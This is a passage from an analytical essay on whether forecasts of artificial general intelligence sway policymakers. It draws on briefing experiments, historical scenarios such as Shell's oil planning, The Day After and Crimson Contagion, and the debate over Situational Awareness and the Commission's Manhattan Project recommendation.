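Vivalt and Coville found two ways to make people pay more attention to such information. The first was to give the number of participants in a study instead of an equivalent margin of error. This doesn't help much with AGI, which has never happened and so has no sample size. The number of experts surveyed is a poor substitute, because experts who have read the same papers are not independent pieces of evidence. The second was to show the middle half of the range as well as the full margin of error. A forecaster can easily do this by giving the dates by which AGI has a 25% and a 75% chance of arriving. They tested this on a question about temperature,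 though, so it might not work as well for AI.

It's also unclear how the preference for good news would carry over to AI forecasts. In the experiment, good news meant that a programme worked better than expected. If officials also discount warnings about danger, they will react too little to a frightening forecast. But an official whose job is to warn about threats may welcome one.

Politics probably affects how officials treat AI forecasts more than it affected how they treated research in Brazil. Hjort and colleagues found no sign that officials there gave extra weight to results that supported their existing views. But *Biased Policy Professionals*, by Banuri, Dercon and Gauri, found this bias among staff of the World Bank and Britain's former development department, and linked it to their ideology. A forecast about AGI touches on China, regulation and the power of large companies, so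 I expect it to meet more of this bias than a study of preschools would.

### Forty-five minutes with a mayor

A second experiment by Hjort and colleagues comes closer than the others to testing whether a meeting can change a policy. It involved 1,818 mayors at a convention in Brasília in 2016. The researchers invited 881 of them, chosen at random, to a session about sending taxpayers reminder letters, a simple way to collect more tax. An experienced local instructor presented the research for 30 minutes, took questions for 15 and gave each mayor a printed summary. About 38% of the invited mayors came.

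Interviewers who didn't know which mayors had been invited phoned the municipalities 15 to 24 months later. About 32% of municipalities in the comparison group used reminders. Attending the session raised the chance of using them by 10.3 percentage points (standard error 5.3; 95% confidence interval from about zero to 21 points). An invitation raised it by roughly 4 points (0.38 × 10.3), since most invited mayors didn't come.

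The session might have worked for reasons other than the evidence. Some mayors may not have known about reminder letters, and the researchers acknowledge that a recommendation without the evidence might have worked as well. That would be encouraging for people who want to influence AI policy, because they could leave out most of the 70 pages.

Reminder letters were about as easy a test as one could design, because they are cheap, uncontroversial and backed by several randomised trials, and a Brazilian mayor can adopt them without asking a legislature. A senator who leaves a briefing convinced that AGI could come by 2030 still has to work out what to do, persuade colleagues and perhaps face companies that oppose her. She also has no trials of how to prepare for AGI to rely on, since no country has built it. I'd therefore treat the 10 points as closer to an upper limit than a typical result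 for a briefing on AI.

The same experiment comes closest to comparing meetings with documents. The researchers later emailed a link to the written summary to the invited mayors who hadn't attended, and relatively few clicked it. This is only weak evidence that documents go unread, because these mayors had already passed up the session and were probably less interested, and some had out-of-date contact details. The mayors who did attend also got the printed summary, so the 10-point effect reflects the session and the summary together. The summary may also have helped the message spread, since the mayors' tax staff came to hold more accurate beliefs about the letters too.

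### When everyone has been briefed and nothing happens

Lack of a good briefing doesn't seem to be the main reason cities fail to adopt ideas that worked in their own trials. *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (DellaVigna, Kim and Linos, 2023) followed up 73 randomised trials that 30 American cities had run with the Behavioural Insights Team's North American office. Most tested a cheap way to influence behaviour through a letter or online message, such as a simpler notice about an unpaid traffic fine. City staff helped design the trials, then got a presentation and a report of a few pages. Years later, 14 of the 15 staff who mentioned the results remembered them correctly, but the cities had adopted only 27% of the ideas.

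Whether an idea worked seems to have made little difference to whether cities adopted it. They adopted 10 of the 33 ideas that had a clearly positive effect (30%) and 10 of the other 40 (25%). In a short summary of *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption*, DellaVigna, Kim and colleagues (2024) report that experts had expected a much larger gap. With so few trials, though, the true gap could be as large as about 25 percentage points. Cities also adopted the ideas with the largest effects somewhat more often than those with the smallest, so these results don't show that cities ignore evidence.

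The difference between old and new letters is much clearer. Cities kept the change in 14 of the 21 cases (67%) where a trial had altered a letter they already sent, but kept the new letter in 6 of the 52 cases (12%) where a trial had introduced one. DellaVigna and colleagues think the main reason is inertia. Someone already sends the existing letter and only has to use the better wording, but a new letter takes staff time and has to be added to somebody's routine.

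The researchers also asked city employees what would help them adopt ideas that had worked. The employees said it would help a lot if decision-makers made adopting them a priority, and they rated stronger evidence and simple reminders as the least helpful options.

Several of these lessons probably apply to AI, though the evidence there is weaker and the changes are much larger. A government that already tests AI models could use a forecast to change what it tests for, which is like rewording a letter it already sends. A new agency is like a new letter, but far more expensive. So a forecaster who wants to change something soon should look for an existing process, such as an annual review of national risks, where a different timeline would lead to a different conclusion.

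### The case for meetings

A 2025 comment on LessWrong argues for meetings in more detail than the three original claims did. The commenter was impressed that Vance had engaged with *AI 2027*, but thought this was still a long way from the administration changing its actions or priorities. They thought that writing something thorough and hoping it would spread had achieved about as much as it could, and wanted Kokotajlo, or another good communicator on the team, to spend more time with policymakers and less on further research.

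In the meetings the commenter had in mind, someone from the team would get to know the 100 to 1,000 most important people, learn how each sees the world and what their politics allows, and look for arguments and proposals that suit them. The team would also draft specific laws or executive orders, build coalitions around them, and write short memos answering the objections they kept hearing. A document can't do much of this, because a senator who fears China and one who fears job losses would both read the same argument.

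The commenter also conceded to the researchers that many professional lobbyists can hold a general conversation about AI but struggle when a staffer asks why programmers can't just write the right goals into an AI, whether what really matters is how fast businesses adopt AI, or why existing laws wouldn't be enough. A bad answer could do more harm than no meeting, since the staffer may conclude that nobody has a good answer. The commenter credited much of the success of *AI 2027* to the years that Kokotajlo and others had spent on questions like these.

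The evidence from the American cities supports part of this argument. If ideas aren't adopted because leaders don't make them a priority, it makes sense to meet the leaders. But in the same cities, a good relationship was often not enough. Staff had worked with the researchers for the length of a trial, on projects they had chosen, and nearly three-quarters of the ideas were still not adopted.

Influence also depends on who is in power. The Swift Centre's director mentions the Centre for Policy Studies, a British think tank that has published the same sort of report for years but has far more influence when its friends in the Conservative Party are in government. An AI researcher visiting an office for the first time doesn't have that advantage. If she builds close ties with one party, she could lose most of her access at the next election, though the other party could still read her forecast.

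Whether the next hour should go to meetings depends heavily on how many people matter. Suppose a team has 1,000 hours to spare, and each meeting takes five hours including preparation and follow-up. It can visit 200 offices. If each visit raises the chance that the office acts by 4 percentage points, well below the 10 points for the Brazilian mayors, the team gains

200 × 0.04 = 8 offices.

Now suppose the team spends the 1,000 hours improving its forecast instead. If a tenth of the 535 voting members of Congress have someone who reads it, that's about 54 offices, and the improvements would have to raise each office's chance of acting by about 15 percentage points to do as well. A second draft seems very unlikely to do that. But if the audience is the 7,000 or so state legislators and a tenth of them read it, the improvements need to add only about 1 point. So the team should spend the time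 talking to people unless its audience is large, in which case it may do better to keep writing.

These numbers are invented, and they leave out how earlier research helps the meetings. If a visitor who can't answer the staffers' questions raises the chance of action by 1 percentage point rather than 4, the same 200 visits gain 2 offices instead of 8. The research is then responsible for the other 6, even if nobody in those offices has read it. Publishing a forecast also lets critics find mistakes, as Johnson did with the *AI 2027* timeline model, while a mistake in a private meeting may go uncorrected.

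A trial could settle much of this argument. Researchers would ask state legislators whether they would accept a 45-minute briefing on AI timelines, then randomly assign those who said yes to get the briefing, the same material as a four-page document, or both. Everyone in the comparison would have been interested enough to agree to a meeting, unlike the mayors who skipped the session in Brasília. After a year, the researchers should compare what the legislators in each group had done, because those in all three groups would probably report finding the material very interesting.

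## Did scenarios in other fields change what governments and firms did?

AI forecasts are too recent for anyone to have checked the archives to see who acted on them. Historians have had decades to study some older scenarios. Three of the best known are Shell's oil scenarios of the early 1970s, a television film about nuclear war and an American pandemic exercise. Each warning reached somebody important, but it's much harder to show that it changed what they did.

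### What Shell's planners saw

Pierre Wack, a planner at the oil company Shell, claimed less for his team's work than others have claimed for it. In the popular version, which strategy+business has helped to spread, he and his colleagues warned Shell's directors of the 1973 energy crisis, the 1979 price shock, the 1986 collapse of the oil market and the fall of the Soviet Union.

Wack (1985) explains in *Scenarios* that Shell used to plan with six-year forecasts that assumed existing trends would continue. In 1971 it began experimenting with scenarios. The first four varied obvious things such as economic growth and the tax that producing countries took on each barrel. The numbers looked reasonable, but managers couldn't use them.

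The planners then looked at how much oil each exporting country had left and how much money its government could usefully spend. Saudi Arabia had enormous reserves but would soon earn more than it could spend. Indonesia badly needed money but had far less oil. Iran's reserves would start to fall, so it would want higher prices rather than higher production. No country had both plenty of oil and plenty of uses for the money, so none had a good reason to pump as much as the oil companies expected to sell.

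In September 1972 Shell's planners showed top management two families of scenarios. In one, the oil supply was disrupted in 1975, when producers and companies were due to renegotiate prices. In the other, there was enough oil, and the planners used this family to show managers how much would have to go right. One version needed what the planners called three miracles. First, exploration had to yield the required reserves in every oil region, though Shell's own staff gave each region only a 30% chance. Second, producers had to willingly empty their oilfields and leave the money in the bank to lose value. Third, there had to be no wars, accidents or unexpected peaks in demand, since there would be no spare capacity to deal with them.

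Top management responded by extending scenario planning to more of the company and deciding to warn the governments of the main oil-consuming countries. The next level of managers also seemed to appreciate the presentations. But within months, Wack found that no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centres were acting on the scenarios. He compared studies of the future to a vacuum cleaner, which turns most of its energy into heat and noise, and thought the studies were even less efficient.

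In 1973 Shell's planners made the disruption their standard forecast and told each group of managers what it would mean for them. Exploration managers were about to lose most of their concessions. Refiners and marketers would be in a low-growth industry, where a year or two of rising demand would no longer absorb any excess capacity they built. For managers who still believed in growth, the planners estimated how much Shell would regret its preparations if the disruption came 5 or 15 years late. AI forecasters could do the same, because an official who doubts that AGI will arrive by 2030 may still want to know what it would cost to prepare for 2030 and then wait until 2045.

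### How much credit do the scenarios deserve?

In October 1973 Arab producers cut supplies, and the price of oil roughly quadrupled. Wack wrote that these events soon convinced any managers who still had doubts. The embargo would have convinced those managers whether or not they had seen a scenario, which weakens the legend that the scenarios changed their minds.

The scenarios therefore gave Shell a head start of about 13 months at most. The planners estimated that a new oil facility usually took about five years to bring into service, so a refinery that Shell decided against in late 1972 wouldn't have opened until about 1977. By the time of the embargo, Shell could have cancelled some orders and thought about what to do next, but it would have owned almost the same refineries and tankers as it would have without the scenarios. Wack describes one concrete change: Shell gave its national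 companies more freedom to respond to the crisis in their own way. Most of his other evidence is about how managers saw the world.

Historians disagree about how much Shell's scenarios achieved. Fosbrook (2017), in *How Scenarios Became Corporate Strategies*, questions the link between the scenarios and Shell's strategy or profits, and argues that business publishers portrayed Wack as a visionary because they were selling the method. Fosbrook also cites three former Shell planners, Michael Jefferson, Roland Kupers and Angela Wilkinson, who consider it an urban legend that the scenarios let Shell anticipate the crises of 1973 and 1979. In Harvard Business Review (2013), Wilkinson and Kupers wrote that Shell's scenario planning was never really about predicting the future. Jefferson (2022), in *A History of Energy and Societal Scenarios for a World in Transition*, likewise presents scenarios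 as a way to notice opportunities and obstacles.

"Urban legend" is a bit too strong if Wack's account of the 1972 presentation is accurate. The planners foresaw a supply disruption and understood why producers would want one, but they got the date wrong and didn't predict the war that set it off. According to *Ghost in a Shell* (Andersson 2021), BP had already predicted in a 1967 study that OPEC, the producers' cartel, would restrict supply. Without Wack, Shell's directors might well have heard the same warning from somebody else.

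Fosbrook notes that General Electric was using scenarios by 1967, before Shell's more famous work, and still lost a lot of market share in the 1980s. It might have lost even more without them, so one company's success or decline doesn't show whether scenarios work.

‘No Solution to the Immediate Crisis’ (Turnbull, 2022) is the best evidence on Shell's side. Turnbull studied Wack's papers and concludes that the forecasts did influence the company. He also used British government archives to trace the warning outside Shell.

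### The prime minister is warned

On 5 October 1971 David Barran, a senior Shell executive, and Victor Rothschild told the British prime minister, Edward Heath, to expect a major world energy crisis in 10 to 25 years. Rothschild had recently retired as Shell's research director and now ran the government's internal think tank.

The Treasury and the trade department expected oil prices to fall. Rothschild wrote a briefing in November, but it was shelved because Heath worried that it would confuse ministers while the trade department was working on an official study. But in the spring of 1972, Heath let the think tank write its own energy report. Rothschild's staff finished it in May 1973, with three scenarios in which oil rose from $2.20 a barrel to $3.75, $6 or $9. Heath saw that it clashed badly with the trade department's study and called a meeting, where Rothschild told ministers that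 prices might quadruple, as they started to do five months later.

Rothschild's staff had also proposed that Britain stop closing coal mines, build power stations that could burn either coal or oil, and charge what electricity cost to produce. But relying more on coal would strengthen the miners' union, which the government was fighting, and higher electricity prices would add to inflation. Burke Trend, a senior civil servant, wrote beside the coal proposal, "with all that this implies for economic and social policy".

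The archives show that the warning reached Heath, that he took it seriously enough to order more work, and that he put it on ministers' agenda. They contain much less evidence of action before the embargo. Officials were still arguing over what "energy conservation" meant, and the first draft of a study concluded that conservation offered no solution to the immediate crisis. On 6 December 1973, with the crisis well under way, Shell's head of planning presented the scenarios to civil servants. He later recalled that the head of the civil service slept through most of the talk, and that the message only got through over lunch.

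Turnbull finds more influence later. In April 1974 a new Labour government used the think tank's conservation study to justify higher electricity prices, though it kept other price controls, and there was a public campaign to save energy. These discussions also included the idea that market prices are the best way to save energy, which Turnbull traces through to the privatisation of the electricity industry under Margaret Thatcher. Carol Weiss called this kind of influence enlightenment. But the idea had other sources too, including free-market economists, and the influence came too late to help Britain prepare for 1973.

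Shell also had its own reasons for warning governments. Turnbull argues that Shell feared they would nationalise or tightly regulate the oil business, and hoped that lower oil use in Britain would weaken OPEC. Andersson also describes the scenarios as tools of influence. The warning was correct anyway, but a minister who gets a forecast from a company, including an AI company, should ask which policies the forecast would make more attractive.

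### The Day After

On 20 November 1983 the American network ABC broadcast *The Day After*, a film in which a nuclear war destroys Lawrence, Kansas. Around 100 million Americans watched it, according to the notes published with *Diary Entry* (Reagan, 1983). President Ronald Reagan had already seen a tape at Camp David, and wrote in his diary on 10 October that the film was very effective and "left me greatly depressed".

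This is far better evidence than Vance's remark about *AI 2027*, because Reagan described his own reaction, in private, on the day he watched the film. But he went on to say that America had to do all it could "to have a deterrent" and to make sure there was never a nuclear war. He already believed in deterrence, and the filmmakers presumably hoped for a different lesson.

By 18 November Reagan was calling the film "anti-nuke" propaganda. His secretary of state, George Shultz, was to appear on ABC straight after the broadcast, and the plan was to use the film to show why America should continue with its policy. This was clearly a political use of the film, but in support of a policy that many of its admirers opposed. The film didn't stop the deployment of new American missiles in Europe. Three days after the broadcast, according to the notes with Reagan's entry for 23 November, the Soviet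 Union walked out of missile talks in Geneva in protest at those missiles.

People who think the film *The Day After* changed history point to Reagan's noticeably more conciliatory speech about the Soviet Union in January 1984 and to the treaty he signed in 1987, which abolished a whole class of nuclear missiles. Reagan is also said to have sent the film's director, Nicholas Meyer, a telegram crediting the film with a part in his arms talks, but Meyer has since said that the telegram is a myth.

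The diary for 18 November gives two other possible causes. Reagan and Shultz discussed setting up a small group of experts on the Soviet Union to help open channels to Moscow. Reagan thought the Soviets were so afraid of an attack that the Americans should tell them nobody intended one. That day he also had what he called "a most sobering experience", a briefing on the plan for responding to a nuclear attack. The military had been working on the plan since he asked for it in October 1981, two years before he saw the film, so the film can't have prompted the briefing.

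That autumn was also unusually frightening. In September a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner with 269 people on board. In November NATO practised the release of nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer, and some Soviet officials may have feared that it was cover for a real attack.

The political scientist Beth Fischer argued in *The Reagan Reversal* (1997) that Reagan's policy changed in these months, and that the film, the exercise and the briefing all contributed. Paul Lettow, in *Ronald Reagan and His Quest to Abolish Nuclear Weapons* (2005), put more weight on Reagan's decades-long hatred of nuclear weapons. These accounts are compatible, since a president who already hated nuclear weapons could still have been shaken by a film about them. But if Lettow is right, Reagan would probably have looked for a deal eventually even without the film. The diary supports, at most,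 the claim that the film strengthened a feeling he already had, during weeks when several other things were doing the same.

### Crimson Contagion

In 2019 the American health department ran a series of exercises called Crimson Contagion, with the main one in August. In the scenario, travellers bring a new strain of flu home from China, 110 million Americans fall ill and 586,000 die. Officials from 19 federal agencies and 12 states took part.

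The *New York Times* obtained a draft of the department's report, dated October 2019, and wrote about it in March 2020. Participants hadn't known which federal agency was in charge. The health department lacked the money and some of the legal authority it needed to lead the response. States were confused about how to ask for equipment, and American factories couldn't make enough masks, syringes and medicines. Cities and states made conflicting decisions about closing schools.

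Much of this happened again in 2020. The health department led the federal response to COVID-19 until the emergency management agency took over in March, and states bid against each other for masks. The White House said it had responded to the exercise with an executive order in September 2019 to improve flu vaccines. Officials may have started on that order before the exercise, and it did not address the shortage of masks or the confusion over who was in charge.

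Crimson Contagion, a pandemic exercise that people often cite as proof that governments ignore warnings, is a poor test of that claim because officials had so little time to act on it. The main exercise ended in August 2019, and the virus was spreading by January 2020. Nobody could have persuaded Congress to pay for new mask factories, and then built them, in five months. Officials could have decided who was in charge, which needed only a meeting and a memo. The exercise is therefore much stronger evidence of failure on problems that were quick and cheap to fix than on those that needed large spending.

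The government also learned little from the exercise that it didn't already know. It had distributed tens of millions of masks from the national stockpile during the 2009 flu pandemic, and successive administrations and Congresses never paid to replace most of them. If officials had known about the shortage for ten years, another report on it probably wouldn't have changed their minds. The exercise also didn't produce a draft law that Congress could pass in an emergency, whereas Treasury officials had partly prepared one for the banks before the 2008 crisis.

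### Scenarios in the laboratory

These three cases can't show whether scenarios usually improve decisions. Experiments are better for that, and their results are mixed.

Philip Tetlock tested scenarios on political experts and described the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). He asked them about the futures of Japan and of Canada, where Quebec might secede. Some then worked through detailed scenarios of how each outcome could happen. The more they imagined, the more likely each outcome seemed, and some gave probabilities that added up to more than 100%.

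Suppose an expert gives Quebec a 30% chance of leaving Canada and a 70% chance of staying. She then considers four ways it might leave, finds each fairly plausible, and gives each a 15% chance, which makes 60% for leaving. If she goes through several ways it might stay and still arrives at 70%, her total is 130%, which is impossible.

The effect was strongest among the experts Tetlock called foxes, who draw on many different ideas and are usually the better forecasters. Hedgehogs, who explain most things with one big idea, more easily dismissed scenarios that didn't fit it. Open-mindedness normally helped the foxes, but here it made them take too many scenarios seriously. Checking that the probabilities add up to one would catch the error, but someone who reads only one vivid scenario can't make that check.

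Other researchers have found that scenarios can help people abandon an old plan. Healey and Hodgkinson (2024), in *Overcoming strategic persistence*, had people play a business game that they could win only by changing strategy partway through. Players who had first imagined several futures for their industry were more likely to believe in a new strategy, and so more likely to switch to the winning one. The exercise helped less when players had done very well with the old strategy. Shell's managers had the same problem in 1972, since building more refineries had served them well for years.

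The experiment shows that scenarios can make people more willing to change course, but the game was set up to reward switching. If the old strategy had still been the best one, players who became more willing to drop it would have done worse. Phadnis and colleagues (2017) found that experts leaned towards more flexible investments after using scenarios, and that how much their judgments changed depended on how confident they had been beforehand. Flexibility is valuable when the future is very uncertain, but it usually costs something. A government that rents computing power for its AI tests can stop paying if progress slows, but will probably pay more per hour than one that buys its own.

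Few people have tested how scenarios affect real policy decisions. *Scenario planning in public policy* (Volkery and Ribeiro, 2009) reviewed how governments use scenarios and found that they mostly serve the early stages of policymaking, such as putting a subject on the agenda, and much less often help with choosing between options. A scenario that gets AGI onto a minister's agenda may therefore have about as much effect as scenarios in government usually have.

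### Why warnings fail

*Warning about War* (2020), by Christoph Meyer, Chiara De Franco and Florian Otto, examines the closely related question of why governments act on some warnings of violent conflict and not others. Meyer and his co-authors think the usual explanation, that leaders didn't listen or lacked political will, puts too much blame on the leaders. They treat a warning as an attempt to persuade, which can fail because the leader doesn't trust the source, the message is vague, or it arrives when she is busy with another crisis. They also caution that warnings look much clearer afterwards than they did at the time, when they were mixed in with many others that turned out to be wrong.

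Heath's case fits this well. He listened to a source he trusted, but two of his own departments told him that prices would fall, and Rothschild and Barran had first warned of a crisis at least ten years away. It isn't obvious that a sensible prime minister should have believed Rothschild and Barran over the Treasury.

Trust in the source can't be the whole explanation, however. Crimson Contagion was the government's own exercise, so officials had little reason to doubt the people who ran it. Even with a better-written report, they would still have had to find money, persuade Congress and settle which department would give up power to another to act on the findings.

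### Which scenarios got used?

The people who acted on these scenarios mostly already had the authority to do so. Shell's directors could reorganise their own company, and Reagan could send Shultz on television. But Heath depended on departments that disagreed with each other, and the health officials depended on Congress. It also helped when the scenario supported something the decision-maker already wanted, as the film did once Reagan had reinterpreted it.

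Follow-up also mattered. After most Shell managers failed to act on the first version of the company's scenarios, its planners came back in 1973 with a new one. *Four decades of business scenarios*, a veteran futurist's history of the method, concludes that scenarios influenced companies' decisions when the team that wrote them stayed together to carry out what it had learned. That is a reason for people who write AI scenarios to keep working with an office after the first briefing. But a company may also keep a planning team together because its managers already listen to it.

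Forecasters may be able to tell in advance which offices are worth briefing. *Scenario planning interventions in organizations* compares a scenario project that succeeded with one that failed, and suggests interviewing participants beforehand to see whether the organisation is ready. In organisations that aren't, people tend to defend a failing strategy, put off hard choices or pass them to someone else. Two cases can't establish a rule, but the interviews take little effort, and someone planning to brief 200 offices on AI could use them to decide which to visit first.

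All of these lessons come from an unrepresentative set of cases. According to *Towards a (Pragmatic) Science of Strategic Intervention*, surprisingly few rigorous evaluations of scenario planning exist, and the literature is full of apparent success stories that are very weak evidence. People remember Shell's scenarios because an oil shock followed, and Crimson Contagion because a pandemic did. Hardly anyone remembers a scenario about something that never happened, even if a company wasted a lot of money preparing for it.

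Suppose 200 firms make plans for the 1970s, and 40 of them write a scenario with an oil shock. The shock comes, and half of those 40 firms do well, as do half of the other 160. Twenty firms can now say that they foresaw the crisis and prospered, and business schools will want to study them. But another 20 foresaw it and did badly, and 80 prospered without foreseeing it. The scenario made no difference, and someone who studied only the first 20 firms could not tell.

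## Can an influential forecast push decisions the wrong way?

A forecast can do more harm than leading a company to waste money preparing for an oil shock that never comes. People who worry about AI have accused forecasters in their own circle of encouraging an arms race with China, attracting investment to the companies they fear, and naming dates that will make everyone look foolish. Forecasters can't control what readers do with their conclusions, so a forecast that influences decisions may make them worse.

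### Taking the premise and leaving the lesson

Most warnings about AGI combine a claim that it could arrive soon and be enormously powerful with a claim that nobody knows how to control it. An official who believes the first claim but is unconcerned by the second has a strong reason to build AGI before China does. Vance's worry that China wouldn't join a pause is a mild example of this reasoning.

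People in AI safety often blame *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay that Leopold Aschenbrenner published in June 2024 after OpenAI fired him, for pushing decisions the wrong way. According to an unofficial *Summary of Situational Awareness*, he extrapolated trends in computing power, spending and algorithms, and concluded that AI could do any remote job by about 2027 and would be vastly superhuman a year later. He thought superintelligence would give whoever had it a decisive military advantage, so he wanted American companies to protect their models from theft and the United States to mount a national effort to stay ahead of China.

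Goldman (2025) reports in *How a 23-year-old former OpenAI researcher turned a viral AI prophecy into profit* that Aschenbrenner's essay spread quickly among investors, policymakers and national security officials, and that Ivanka Trump praised it on social media. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who had overlapped with Aschenbrenner at OpenAI, told Goldman he had the sense that a general would read it and decide it required action. Some AI safety researchers felt betrayed because they thought Aschenbrenner had turned their arguments for caution into a sales pitch.

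Aschenbrenner wanted America to stay ahead, so an official who reads him and calls for a race has broadly understood him. But the lesson other AI safety researchers had been teaching got lost. In *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI*, an Effective Altruism Forum discussion, one participant wrote that the movement had always tried to convince people that superintelligence was imminent and immensely powerful, and should have expected some of them to ignore the warnings and try to build it first. Another replied that AI's power becomes obvious anyway as it arrives, and asked whether he was supposed to lie about it.

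### The Manhattan Project recommendation

On 19 November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), a 12-member panel that advises Congress, started that discussion by calling for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. USCC's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) lists this first among its ten key recommendations. Under the recommendation, Congress would let the government sign broad multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data centre companies, and the Defense Department would give the AI industry's supplies its "DX" priority rating.

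People suspected that the Commission got the idea from Aschenbrenner's essay, and the timing makes that plausible. The essay came out four months before 11 October, the date the Commission's report was current to, so it passes the hoop test unless the commissioners had settled on the idea before June. But the timing doesn't establish where they got it.

Michael Kuiken, one of the commissioners, has said that he proposed it. In Axios' *US-China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025), he recalled telling his colleagues to assume that China could surprise them at any time, and not to wait for the intelligence agencies to discover that China was ahead. He didn't mention Aschenbrenner or any forecast, but this is only weak evidence that no forecast influenced him, because Axios published an edited excerpt in which nobody asked him where he got the idea.

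Kuiken could easily have had the idea without the essay. He had been national security adviser to Chuck Schumer, then the Senate's Democratic leader, and had worked on the CHIPS and Science Act, as he explained in Texas National Security Review's *25 Years of the US-China Commission* (2026). That law began as the Endless Frontier Act, named after Vannevar Bush's plan for government science after the Second World War. Someone with that background might naturally think of the Manhattan Project. The Hoover Institution also lists him as a member of an advisory council at Anthropic. If he already had contacts like that in 2024, he could have heard about AGI directly from the companies.

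According to *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), people in Silicon Valley had already discussed a Manhattan Project for superintelligence for years when Aschenbrenner published his essay and the idea went mainstream. If that's right, the essay might have made the proposal sound respectable to commissioners who never read it.

The text of the recommendation provides further evidence, most of it against close borrowing. The summary of Aschenbrenner's essay defines AGI as AI that can do all remote jobs, whereas the Commission wanted systems that "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". Neither of the Commission's two specific actions addresses the theft of AI models, one of Aschenbrenner's main concerns. The report also refers several times to "ChatGPT-3", which never existed, an odd mistake for anyone who had just read 165 pages about the progress of OpenAI's models.

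A journalist who went through the Commission's 793 pages found only a handful of mentions of AGI, all in the passages recommending the race. In ChinaTalk's *The China Commission's Report*, an interview about the following year's report, commissioner Leland Miller said that commissioners drive the agenda and that staff often object when a claim lacks evidence. The AGI proposal seems to have come from the commissioners and received little research. That fits Kuiken's account, but it could also have happened because a commissioner was excited by an essay they read over the summer.

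All 12 members approved the report, so a full explanation must also account for why the other 11 agreed with Kuiken. One of them, Jacob Helberg, advised the chief executive of the software company Palantir and told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI" (Martina and Tong, 2024). The essay could have made some of the 11 more receptive even if Kuiken had never heard of it.

On this evidence, *Situational Awareness* probably made the recommendation somewhat more likely, mainly by spreading the idea in Washington, but nothing public shows that any commissioner relied on it. An investigator could learn a lot by asking Kuiken when he first proposed the programme and whether he had read the essay by then. Dated drafts would be even more useful.

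The recommendation may also have done little harm so far, because the Commission can only advise and Congress doesn't appear to have created the programme. People also disagree about whether the recommendation was a bad idea. Someone who thinks China will race whatever America does would call it prudent. Hyperdimensional's *Questions Unasked and Unanswered* doubts that nuclear weapons are a useful guide to AGI, but grants that Aschenbrenner offers a better parallel in the enormous cost of the data centres.

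The worst case would be a race that starts because one side wrongly believes the other has already begun. In the late 1950s, American politicians warned of a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union. The claim helped to justify a large military build-up, and new intelligence then showed that the Soviets had four intercontinental missiles while the United States had dozens. In its published plans from 2017, China aimed to lead the world in AI by 2030, but the targets looked more like ordinary industrial growth than a race to superintelligence. Public plans are a poor guide to secret ones, so Helberg may still have been right, but the Commission needed better evidence than it published.

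### Forecasts that help themselves come true

A forecast can bring AGI closer by persuading investors to fund it or rivals to pursue it. A former strategist in the effective altruism movement told Goldman that talk of a "race to AGI" becomes a self-fulfilling prophecy, and that Aschenbrenner was now "meaningfully providing capital".

Aschenbrenner launched a hedge fund alongside the essay, with early money from investors including Nat Friedman and the founders of the payments company Stripe. The fund returned 47% after fees in the first half of 2025 and managed more than $1.5 billion by October. Graham Duncan, an investor who now advises the fund, said he found the essay provocative. Goldman also describes a large technology fund that reportedly kept its shares during the panic over the Chinese model DeepSeek R1, after an analyst said, "Leopold says it's fine." If the story is true, a forecaster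 changed an investment decision within days, and there is no comparable evidence for most forecasts in government.

But very little of this money necessarily reaches anyone who builds AI. The fund buys shares in public companies, mostly from other investors. Early in 2025 it disclosed about $459 million in Intel call options, which are rights to buy Intel's shares at a set price. Intel receives nothing when one trader buys these options from another. Heavy buying can raise a company's share price and make it cheaper for the company to raise money later, but this helps the company much less than receiving $459 million would.

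Even money that does go straight into AI development may not bring AGI forward by much. In the simplified version of Cotra's model, effective computation grows 3.6-fold a year. Suppose a forecast makes every developer spend 10% more from now on, and that this buys 10% more effective computation. The time saved is

log(1.1) / log(3.6) ≈ 0.07 years,

or about 27 days. With the faster growth that Epoch AI measured, it's about 15 days. A race that doubled everyone's spending would save six and a half months at the slower rate and three and a half at the faster one. So a forecast would have to do far more than attract one hedge fund to shift the date noticeably. It could still make the outcome worse without changing the date much, for example by persuading a company to skip safety tests because it thinks a rival is close behind.

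Showing that a forecast caused a race would take evidence from inside the organisations that are racing. The best evidence would be a company's board paper or a Chinese planning document that raised a budget above the earlier plan and gave the forecast as the reason. Some readers of *Situational Awareness* worried that it was at least as likely to spur Beijing as Washington, since anyone can read it online. That fear is reasonable, but it's a guess until somebody finds such a document.

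A strong rival explanation is that the leading AI companies already believed AGI might be close. A longtime AI governance expert told Goldman that Aschenbrenner had taken what was common wisdom inside those companies and packaged it well. The essay is more likely to have changed what outsiders did, but many of them were already eager to invest in AI.

People who fear a race have encouraged one through policy as well as forecasts. In the forum discussion, one participant pointed out that many AI policy people support controls on exports of AI chips to China, and argued that no policy could be worse for preventing an arms race. If China did speed up, it would be hard to tell how much was a response to an essay and how much to losing access to the chips.

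### When the date passes

The date in the title of *AI 2027* creates a different problem. In the first days of 2026, newspapers reported that Kokotajlo had changed his mind. The *Irish Examiner* ran a version of a *Guardian* article under the headline "AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity".

The forecasters replied that month in AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, writing that articles in the *Guardian*, the *Independent* and several other outlets contained substantial errors. Some articles implied that the forecasters had been confident about 2027. Several compared the most likely year in the old forecast with a median-based figure from the new one. Some also treated the default result on the team's website as Kokotajlo's view, although it used Lifland's assumptions.

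Comparing a forecast's most likely year with its median can make the forecast seem to have moved later when it hasn't. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 5% chance of arriving in 2026, 15% in 2027, 12% in 2028, 10% in 2029, 9% in 2030, and smaller chances in each later year. Her most likely year is 2027, but her median is 2030, when the cumulative probability passes 50%. A reporter who quotes 2027 one year and 2030 the next will announce a three-year delay, even if the forecaster hasn't changed her numbers.

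Still, the reporters were right about the direction. These are the medians for AGI that the project published:

| When | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025, when *AI 2027* came out | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

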